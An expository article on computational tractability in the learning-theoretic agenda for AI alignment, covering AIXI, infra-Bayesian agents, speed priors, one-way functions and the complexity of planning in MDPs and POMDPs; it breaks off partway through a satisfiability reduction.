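# Computational tractability and efficiently learnable priors in the learning-theoretic agenda

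## Agents, priors and what counts as efficient

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy first described it in 2018 and revised her account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals are the ones people intended. With a good enough theory, researchers could prove that a given design is aligned, or at least conjecture it on strong grounds, and the only remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions. The programme draws on learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs, and complexity theory, which studies how much computing time a problem takes.

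The learning-theoretic agenda starts from an ideal agent that no computer can run. Kosoy lists this problem first because a theory of agents should cover real agents, which have tight limits on computation.

### A robot in two rooms

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. At each time step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to make the sum of its rewards large.

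A cleaning robot in a two-room flat can either *stay* and clean the room it is in or try to *cross* to the other room. Staying earns 1 per step in the left room and 2 in the right room, which is dirtier. Crossing earns nothing, and it succeeds only half the time because of a high doorsill. The robot starts in the left room.

If the robot can see which room it is in, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the current state is visible and, together with the action, determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The best long-run policy here depends only on the current room: the robot crosses if it is on the left and stays if it is on the right. Crossing the sill takes two steps on average, so this policy earns about 2T − 4 over T steps.

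If the robot loses its camera and has only a dust meter that works during cleaning, the state is hidden and the environment becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). After one attempt to cross, the robot is equally likely to be in either room. A second attempt does not improve the odds, because it may take the robot back. The robot has to clean for a step to find out where it is, and a good policy has to depend on the whole history.

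Regret is the reward an agent loses over T steps compared with the best policy for the true environment. A robot that never leaves the left room earns T, so its regret is about T − 4, which grows linearly with T. A learner's regret should grow more slowly than T, so that its loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the robot has its camera back but does not know whether cleaning the right room gives a reward of 2 or 0. Its hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers, has two members, and its prior might give each a weight of one half. A simple plan is to cross, clean once, and come back if there was no reward. If the reward is 2, the robot loses nothing by following this plan. If the reward is 0, it wastes two steps on each of the two crossings and one on cleaning, so its expected regret is 5, however large T is.

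That loss stays small because the robot can undo its mistake. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter of an MDP to measure how quickly an agent can recover. The diameter is the smallest D such that, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. The flat has diameter 2. An MDP with a finite diameter is called *communicating*.

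Now suppose the robot doesn't know whether the door leads to the right room, which pays 2, or to a staircase, and that a robot at the bottom of the stairs earns nothing for ever. The staircase is a trap, an irreversible transition after which good reward is out of reach. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until the robot goes through the door, so it learns nothing by waiting. If it goes through after s steps, its regret is at least T − s with the staircase and at least s − 4 with the room. The two regrets add up to at least T − 4, so no policy can keep regret low under both hypotheses, no matter how much computing power it has. Kosoy gives a simpler example with two environments. In one, action A leads to reward −1 for ever and action B to +1 for ever, and in the other the two are swapped.

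### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment. Each hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The prior weight of q is 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of the action at step k in one line. With x_t standing for the observation and the reward of step t together, it comes to this:

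$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\ \max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\ \max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\sum_{q\,\to\,x_1\dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program q that prints x_1 to x_m when a universal computer runs it on the actions a_1 to a_m. These programs reproduce the history so far and would go on to produce one particular future. The bracket is the total reward in that future, from now until the agent's life ends at step m. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. They average over what the environment might return and take the best action at each of the agent's turns, through the last step. The agent learns by dropping every program that the history has contradicted.

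Hutter calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable: a program can converge to its choices but cannot determine when it has reached them. By definition, AIXI does best on average over its prior, but its class of environments includes every computable staircase, so, as Kosoy points out, it satisfies no regret bound over that class.

### Deciding by the worst case

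The infra-Bayesian agent, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, differs from AIXI in what it takes as a hypothesis. On the podcast AXRP (2021) she introduced infra-Bayesianism as a framework for nonrealizability, the situation in which the true environment is not in the hypothesis class. In the simplest case a hypothesis is a convex set C of probability distributions (convex meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member), and the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst-case expectation:

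$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

In the door example, suppose the robot must make a permanent choice about whether to go through. Staying yields a long-run reward of 1 per step, while crossing yields 2 if there is a room behind the door and 0 if there are stairs. A Bayesian robot that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a room expects 1.2 from crossing, so it crosses. An infra-Bayesian robot might hold only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. Its worst-case expectation for crossing is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, less than the 1 it gets by staying, so it stays. If evidence narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.8, the worst case rises to 1.1 and the robot crosses. The full agent has a prior over many such sets of probabilities and weighs their worst cases against each other, so it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

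Such agents are useful to the agenda because, in practice, any hypothesis class an agent can feasibly work with contains only environments that are feasible to simulate, and the real world is too complex to be one of them. A single distribution assigns a probability to every detail of the world and will get some of them badly wrong, but a set of distributions can be right about part of the world and leave the rest open.

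A betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the damage. There are two yes-or-no questions, and for each, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask the player, who may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer doesn't influence the truth, values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, has a set that includes every way Omega might select the question. Whatever she would answer, betting has a negative expected value under some member of the set,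 while declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines.

### Polynomial time and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of its input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible" and is used that way in this literature, although a polynomial running time such as n⁵⁰ would also be useless in practice.

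Whether a planning method counts as efficient depends heavily on what one counts as the input. A hundred lamps, each on or off, take a few lines to describe but have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of the description.

Theorists show that a problem is hard by reducing other hard problems to it. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices, meaning k vertices all joined to one another. A proposed clique is easy to check even when finding one is hard. A problem is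 NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. PSPACE contains NP and consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of many moves. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. Nearly everyone in the field believes that neither NP-hard nor PSPACE-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but no one has proved it.

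A hypothesis can be hard to compute without being hard to learn. A reader's comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner who must identify an unknown function on graphs. The function returns either the size of the largest clique or the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart with one query, because on a complete graph of n vertices the clique function returns n and the other returns 1. A reply accepts the example but argues that such cases are contrived, and that no class people could write down in advance and feasibly learn is at all likely to contain an exact description of the universe. The computational argument for infra-Bayesian agents relies on this unproven judgement about plausible classes.

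NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, which a learner may never encounter. Results about learning therefore often start from assumptions about typical instances, and two such assumptions recur in this subject.

One is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of inverting it on a random input. The standard candidate is multiplying two large random primes, which is quick, while no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors. If one-way functions exist, a short, fast program containing a random key can produce output that no polynomial-time observer can tell from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could find the program and predict the rest of its output. Kosoy notes that recent research ties one-way functions to the difficulty of computing time-bounded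 Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints given data within a time limit. Computing this is close to finding the simplest feasible explanation of one's observations.

The other assumption is that noisy parity is hard. Someone picks a secret subset of n positions. The learner receives random strings of n bits, each with a label that says whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd (1) or even (0). With secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has label 1. If all the labels are correct, the learner can recover the subset from little more than n examples by solving linear equations. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, for example, a number of examples proportional to n still determines the secret, since the true subset will agree with about 90 per cent of the labels and every other subset with about half. But checking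 all subsets takes 2ⁿ trials, and the best known general algorithms are only slightly faster. Noisy parity is a standard example of a computational-statistical gap, in which the data suffice in principle but no known efficient algorithm can use them.

### What a frugal universal prior would have to do

Kosoy's proposed replacement for the Solomonoff prior is what she calls a frugal universal prior, or more exactly a family of them. Her 2023 account sets four requirements:

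1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, finding an approximately optimal policy is feasible, for instance in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If one assumes traps away, there is a feasible learning algorithm with a good regret bound.

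She thinks that efficient learning is probably a strictly stronger requirement than efficient planning. It is difficult to find a prior that is simple and rich and also allows both efficient planning and efficient learning. The Solomonoff prior is simple and rich but allows neither.

Some priors do allow an agent to approach Bayes-optimal behaviour in polynomial time, the simplest being priors over MDPs with few states. For an unknown MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, Jaksch and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret after T steps is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the time only doubles the bound. They also showed that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(DSAT) in general. In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, Boone and Zhang (2024) present what they describe as the first tractable algorithm with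 optimal regret, with a bound of order √(HSAT). H, which they write as sp(h*), measures how much total reward can depend on the starting state. In the robot's flat, H is 4, the reward forgone in two steps of crossing.

In an MDP with linear features, each state-action pair has a list of d numbers, its features, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those numbers. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) credits Jin and colleagues with the result that, under any policy, the expected future reward of an action is a weighted sum of the same d features. This makes the models useful because the learner can estimate d weights for each time step instead of a separate value for every state, even when the number of states is enormous. Kernel MDPs replace the finite list with a measure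 of similarity between state-action pairs, which can be equivalent to using infinitely many features. In both cases, someone has to supply the features or the similarity measure beforehand.

Kosoy has three complaints about all these priors. One is that they require the MDP to be communicating, while the real world contains traps such as cliffs. The requirement can be weakened slightly. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), it is enough that the best achievable average reward be the same from every state, which allows a one-way door into an equally good room but still rules out cliffs. Dropping the requirement altogether makes approximating the Bayes-optimal policy NP-hard, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem either, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*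 calls traps a big open question for both theories.

The second complaint is that these priors usually contain no form of Occam's razor. A typical prior over ten-state MDPs gives no more weight to an environment whose states follow one simple rule than to one that needs a separate entry for every transition.

Her remaining complaint, that such models are too limited to describe the real world, may be the hardest to address. Even the hundred lamps have 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many to store in a table. Faster computers would not help, because the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues applies to every algorithm, whatever its running time. With that many states, the bound leaves room for heavy losses until T is astronomically large. Linear features avoid the table only if the world is linear in features that someone already knows.

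## Uncomputable ideal agents and their time-bounded versions

### Why no program can compute the prior

The Solomonoff prior's weight for a string x, written M(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when that program finishes printing x. But some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print anything, and no general test can tell the two apart. So one can never be sure that the running total is close to M(x).

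Leike and Hutter (2017) give a short proof that no program can compute M in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose some program could. Another program could then use it to write a sequence, printing at each step a bit whose probability under M, given the bits so far, is at most one half. M would give the first t bits of this sequence a weight of at most 2^(−t). But if the program that writes the sequence is 1,000 bits long, M must give every beginning of the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−1000). These two bounds contradict each other once the sequence reaches 1,001 bits.

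A similar argument shows that AIXI is uncomputable. If AIXI were computable, so would be an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts exactly as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 on every step once the agent deviates. This environment would have some fixed positive weight in AIXI's prior. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy, while the expected reward from deviating would be at least that weight. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

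### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts uncomputable problems by how far out of reach they are. Leike and Hutter place the parts of AIXI as follows.

| Object | Level | What an ordinary computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The prior weight M(x) | Σ⁰₁, lower semicomputable | Produce estimates that only rise and approach the true value |
| The probability of the next symbol | Δ⁰₂, limit-computable | Produce estimates that approach the true value but may move up and down on the way |
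| AIXI to within ε of optimal | Δ⁰₂, limit-computable | Name an action, revise it finitely often and end on a good one, with no sign that the revisions are over |
| Exactly optimal AIXI | At most Δ⁰₃ | No such procedure in general; with an oracle for the halting problem, the revisions would end on an optimal action |

Exact optimality is harder to compute because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values may keep swapping order forever, so the choice never settles. Accepting any action within ε of the best avoids this. Hutter's description of AIXI as limit-computable is therefore safe only for the approximately optimal version, and only with the definition of long-run value that Leike and Hutter prefer to his original one. With the original definition, even the approximate version is not limit-computable.

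An agent that already knows its environment can compute an approximately optimal policy, provided the environment is computable and never stops producing observations. So AIXI's uncomputability comes from its prior, while planning adds an enormous but finite amount of computation. Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since no ordinary computer can even approximate an agent that isn't limit-computable. The requirement is weak because it doesn't limit how long a good answer takes.

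### Levin search

The oldest repair is Levin search, which Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, dates to 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check. Given a fast function g and a target x, it looks for a y with g(y) = x, such as a pair of factors whose product is x. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the method: run all programs side by side, give each program p a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, and check every output. If p finds an answer, the search ends within

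$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot\big(\text{running time of }p+\text{time to check its answer}\big)$$

For a 20-bit program, Levin search's constant factor is 2^20, or about a million. This factor does not depend on the input x, so if any program solves the problem in polynomial time, Levin search does too. It is therefore optimal in theory but impractical for most purposes, because useful programs are much longer than 20 bits.

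Hutter points out that reinforcement learning does not fit this form, because nobody has a quick way to check that an action was the best one. His own algorithm instead searches for programs together with proofs that they solve the problem within a stated time, and runs the one with the best time bound. This reduces the factor in front of the bound to 5, but adds a constant that grows as L²·2^L for a proof of L bits. For a 1,000-bit proof, the constant exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps.

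### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first considers the obvious way to bound AIXI, which is to keep its formula and admit only hypotheses of at most l bits that run within time t. Each action then takes time of order

$$(|A|\cdot|X|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of possible percepts (an observation with its reward) and h the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 20 steps, the first factor alone is about 10¹². Hutter dismisses the result as practically useless. In chess, it would be superior only to players that search by brute force in time t, and those are very poor players.

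His alternative, AIXItl, puts the limits on whole agents. Each candidate is a program of at most l bits that outputs an action at every step, along with an estimate of the reward still to come. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest estimate. Left at that, a program that always printed an enormous number would win, so AIXItl admits only programs for which there is a proof, of at most l_P bits, that the estimate never exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's own mixture. The procedure is:

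1. At the start, write out all strings of l_P bits, keep those that are valid proofs about some program, and drop any program longer than l.
2. At each step, run every remaining program for time t. If a program has not answered by then, set its estimate to zero.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept and go back to 2.

The setup takes time of order l_P²·2^(l_P), and each later step takes time of order t·2^l. AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any admissible program. This guarantee does not cover a program that acts well but cannot give a high, provable estimate for its actions.

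For l = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, programs to run. If each runs for a billion steps, choosing a single action takes about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need forty trillion years. One hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, far too short for an interesting agent, and each additional bit doubles the computation. The setup takes even more computation, since Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs. For fixed l and t, AIXItl formally runs in polynomial time because the computation per action does not grow with the length of the history, but that computation is exponential in the program length l.

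### Speed priors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber changed the weights instead. His speed prior penalizes a hypothesis for its running time as well as its length. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he starts from the postulate that the total weight of all strings that no program can compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse his prior, S_Fast, alongside a variant of their own, S_Kt. If t(p,x) is the time p takes to print x, the priors are (up to a constant factor for S_Fast):

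$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Suppose a 10-bit program prints the data in a million steps and a 20-bit program prints it in a thousand. The Solomonoff prior gives the shorter program about a thousand times more weight. Under S_Kt the two weigh almost the same, because a thousandfold gain in speed makes up for ten extra bits. Under S_Fast, where each bit of program length counts double, the shorter program again has about a thousand times more weight.

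Both priors predict well on a sequence that some polynomial-time program generates, and their number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length n. S_Kt also predicts well on random sources whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate. Its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most order √(n log n). Filan and colleagues could not prove this for S_Fast and suspect that it is false.

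Their methods for approximating the priors take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. They also prove that neither can be approximated in polynomial time, again using a contrary sequence. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt, another could use it to print the less likely bit at every step. A predictor using the approximation would get every bit of that sequence wrong, but its guarantee allows only about log n errors in the first n bits of a sequence computable in polynomial time.

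No predictor can run in polynomial time and also learn every sequence that a polynomial-time program can generate, which restricts what a frugal universal prior can be. A polynomial-time learner can still succeed if it has more time than its hypotheses do. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 construction by Vovk that fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and lets the maximum program length grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. The resulting predictor runs in polynomial time, but its hypothesis class is small. If the length limit is log₂ n bits, a million symbols of data allow programs of only about twenty bits.

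Another advantage of S_Fast is that approximating it takes only polynomial time along a sequence generated by a polynomial-time program p, whereas the bound for S_Kt remains exponential. But the bound for S_Fast contains the factor 2^(2ℓ(p)), which is about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program.

### Time limits and composition

A factor exponential in program length appears in Levin search, AIXItl and S_Fast. Kosoy concludes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that restricting the programs in Solomonoff's prior typically gives agents that are computable but still intractable. She suggests this may be because such restrictions are "extraneous to the compositional properties" of the language of programs.

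Programs make a powerful language because one can build large ones from small ones, feeding the output of one into another or calling one inside a loop. Under a time limit t, however, a hypothesis built from two admissible parts may itself be inadmissible. Two programs that each take 0.6t are within the limit, but running one after the other exceeds it. Similarly, a program that takes a thousand steps takes a million if a loop calls it a thousand times. The limit also leaves the remaining programs without any common structure that would help a learner, so the methods above end up trying them one at a time. Averaging over a huge class can be fast if the class has the right structure, as in context tree weighting. Kosoy's diagnosis, which is plausible but unproven, is that the language is the problem, and she wants a different one built from operations that keep planning and learning feasible.

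### Short, fast programs and one-way functions

Perhaps a cleverer search could find the right program without trying them all. Whether it can depends on how hard it is to compute time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length K^t(x) of the shortest program that prints an n-bit string x within t(n) steps. Unlike the version without a time limit, K^t(x) can be computed by running every program of up to roughly n bits for t(n) steps, but this takes about 2ⁿ·t(n) steps in total.

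Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, with ε a positive constant, two statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions exist.
- K^t is mildly hard on average. That is, for some polynomial q, every randomized polynomial-time algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/q(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

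The equivalence rests on no unproven assumption, but nobody has proved either statement.

Liu and Pass construct a one-way function from the hardness of K^t. They start with an easily computed function that takes a number k and a string, runs the first k bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and returns k and the output. Anyone who could invert this function could compute K^t(z) by looking for a 1-bit program that prints z, then a 2-bit program, and so on until one is found. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert, and a standard construction turns this mild hardness into a full one-way function.

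The converse uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator expands a random key, or seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. That string has a short, fast program (the generator plus its seed), while almost no truly random string has one, so an efficient algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could tell the two apart. Earlier researchers had used this argument to show that K^t is hard in the worst case, but it does not show that K^t is hard on average. A generator that stretches 100 bits to 200 produces at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible strings, and an algorithm could fail on exactly those strings and be right on almost all others. Liu and Pass therefore constructed a generator that adds only about log n bits and preserves nearly all the randomness of its seed. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm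 with few errors overall must get many of them right.

Worst-case hardness alone is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass cite a result by Hirahara that derives average-case hardness from worst-case hardness, but only against algorithms that report failure instead of giving a wrong answer. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports that, if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when it is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, to approximate a variant of Kolmogorov complexity defined relative to a distribution.

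An average over all n-bit strings is an odd test for a learner, since most of these strings contain nothing to learn. Answering "n" is nearly right for almost all of them. Later work concerns data with structure. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if there is some efficiently samplable source whose output is hard, on average, to compress almost optimally. Impagliazzo and Levin proved a related theorem about prediction in 1990, which Liu and Pass recall. It states that one-way functions exist if and only if universal extrapolation is infeasible, where universal extrapolation is the task of sampling a realistic continuation of a string from any polynomial-time source.

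If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can find nearly shortest descriptions, or sample correct continuations, for every efficiently computable source. These theorems guarantee that hard sources exist, but they don't show that a robot's camera is one of them. A computationally efficient universal prior is still possible, but it will have to leave out sources such as a pseudorandom generator with a secret key, or treat their output as coin flips. A learner that treats the output as coin flips predicts it almost as well as any other polynomial-time observer, because the others can't predict it either.

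## The cost of planning in a known environment

An agent that already knows its environment still has to work out what to do. For an MDP with few states this is easy. Value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. If V_k(s) is the best expected reward from state s with k steps left, then V_0(s) = 0 and

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big)$$

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that s' comes next. In the robot's flat, V_1 is 1 on the left and 2 on the right. With two steps left, a robot on the left gets 2 by staying and only 1.5 by trying to cross. With three steps left the two options tie at 3, and with four or more, crossing is better.

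Each step backwards takes one calculation for every combination of state, action and next state. If the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon (the number of steps) are all at most K, the total is of order K⁴, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note. With an infinite horizon, planners often discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. The best values V(s) are then the smallest numbers for which

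$$V(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

holds for every s and a. This is a linear program with one unknown per state, and computers solve linear programs in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that MDP planning is among the hardest problems in polynomial time, so that large numbers of parallel processors probably cannot speed it up much. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, add that efficiency in theory had not yet given practical algorithms for large problems.

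### Many objects, many states

Like the hundred lamps, a world of n objects with m possible states each has a short description but mⁿ joint states. Value iteration updates all of them in each iteration.

If the objects don't interact, the agent can act on all of them at once, and the rewards add up, then it can plan for each object separately and planning no longer takes exponential time. Interaction makes the problem hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, studied a controller that routes jobs through a network of queues and decides which job each server takes next. The network has a short description, but its state includes the length of every queue. They proved the problem EXP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm,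 so this one has none either, whereas NP-hardness would rule one out only if P ≠ NP. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, by Mundhenk and colleagues, likewise reports that for some very succinct descriptions no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy.

So a prior that admits every environment with a short description cannot meet Kosoy's planning requirement, even when the agent sees the whole state. The hypothesis language has to exclude some kinds of interaction.

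### Hidden states

Suppose the robot has lost its camera again and has a dust meter that works at every step but is unreliable. It reads "high" with probability 0.9 in the right room and 0.1 in the left, and the robot learns its earnings only at the end. The robot can keep a belief, a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief b' is

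$$b'(s')\ \propto\ P(o\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

After the robot attempts to cross, it is equally likely to be in either room. A "high" reading then raises the probability that it is in the right room to 0.9, and if the robot stays put, a second "high" reading raises that probability to about 0.99. These probabilities make up the robot's belief, which contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs.

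That MDP has far too many states. With two actions and two readings there are 4ᵗ histories after t steps, or about 10¹² after twenty, and each may lead to a different belief. Rounding the beliefs helps only when there are few underlying states. With a hundred states, rounding probabilities to the nearest tenth still leaves about 4 × 10¹³ beliefs. These two obstacles are known as the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality, respectively.

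Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Polynomial memory is enough because a planner can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and erase each branch once it knows its value. To show hardness, they reduced the problem of deciding whether a quantified formula is true. Take

$$\forall x\ \exists y:\ (x\text{ or }y)\text{ and }(\text{not }x\text{ or not }y)$$

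which is true because y can always be the opposite of x. The reduction turns the formula into a game against chance:

1. Chance secretly picks one of the clauses (the bracketed parts), here each with probability one half.
2. The game goes through the variables in order. For a variable under "for all", a coin sets the value and the agent sees it. For a variable under "there exists", the agent chooses the value.
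3. At the end, the agent pays a penalty of 1 if the secret clause is false.

The POMDP is small because the hidden state only has to record the randomly chosen clause and whether the values so far have made it true. The agent never sees which clause was chosen, so it is certain to avoid the penalty only if its choices make every clause true for every outcome of the coin flips. A policy that does this exists exactly when the formula is true. In the example, the agent looks at x and picks the opposite value for y. If the quantifiers are swapped, the agent has to choose y before it sees x, so the formula is false and the agent incurs the penalty with probability at least one quarter.

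For a false formula with many variables, the expected penalty can be exponentially small. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to show that approximate planning is also PSPACE-hard, but only for errors that small. It also proves that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when the agent must guard against several possible starting states. For larger errors, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena and colleagues) shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum either cannot exist or would make complexity classes such as P and NP equal. Planning remains hard even when the agent is restricted to simpler policies. Dobson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy that uses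 only the current observation is NP-hard, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best policy with a short description in a class that contains NP.

The problem becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs. Brice and colleagues credit this result, for both discounted and undiscounted rewards, to Madani, Hanks and Condon. It holds even for an agent that observes nothing, whose plan is just a list of actions. The question is then whether any list reaches a goal with more than a given probability. As Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, no one can say in advance how long a plan might have to be, so a search that has found nothing may not have tried long enough plans.

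Undecidability matters less than PSPACE-hardness for an agent that accepts approximations. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, all rewards after about 920 steps add less than 0.01 to the discounted total. A planner can ignore those later steps and solve a finite problem, but the computation required may still grow exponentially with the number of steps that remain.

### Traps and the Bayes-optimal policy

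A Bayesian agent with a prior over several MDPs has a hidden state even if it can see everything around it, because it cannot see which MDP is the true one. Its Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. Finding that policy is purely a planning problem, since the prior and Bayes' rule determine how every possible observation would change the agent's beliefs.

Kosoy discusses this problem in *Computational complexity of RL with traps*. If there are no traps and the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, a simple method approaches Bayes-optimal performance in polynomial time. It draws one MDP at random according to the current beliefs, follows the best policy for that MDP for a while, and then draws again. This fails with traps because an agent that keeps acting on random guesses will eventually enter one. When she wrote the post, Kosoy knew of no hardness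 result for deterministic MDPs and said she would not be very surprised by either answer. A later addendum reports that the problem is NP-hard even for deterministic MDPs, and that the hardness extends to approximations with an error of order one over the number of hypotheses.

A reduction from the satisfiability problem gives a bound of this kind. That problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes all m clauses true, and it is NP-hard. In the reduction, the robot moves through a corridor of n rooms, one for each variable, and each room has two doors leading onward. The left door of room j stands for "x_j is true" and the right door for "x_j is false". The prior gives equal weight to m hypotheses, one for each clause. Under the hypothesis for the clause "x₁ or not x₃", the left door of room 1 and the right door of room 3 lead to a charging dock, where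 the robot earns 1 per step forever. Every other door leads to the next room or, in the last room, to the staircase, where the robot earns nothing forever.

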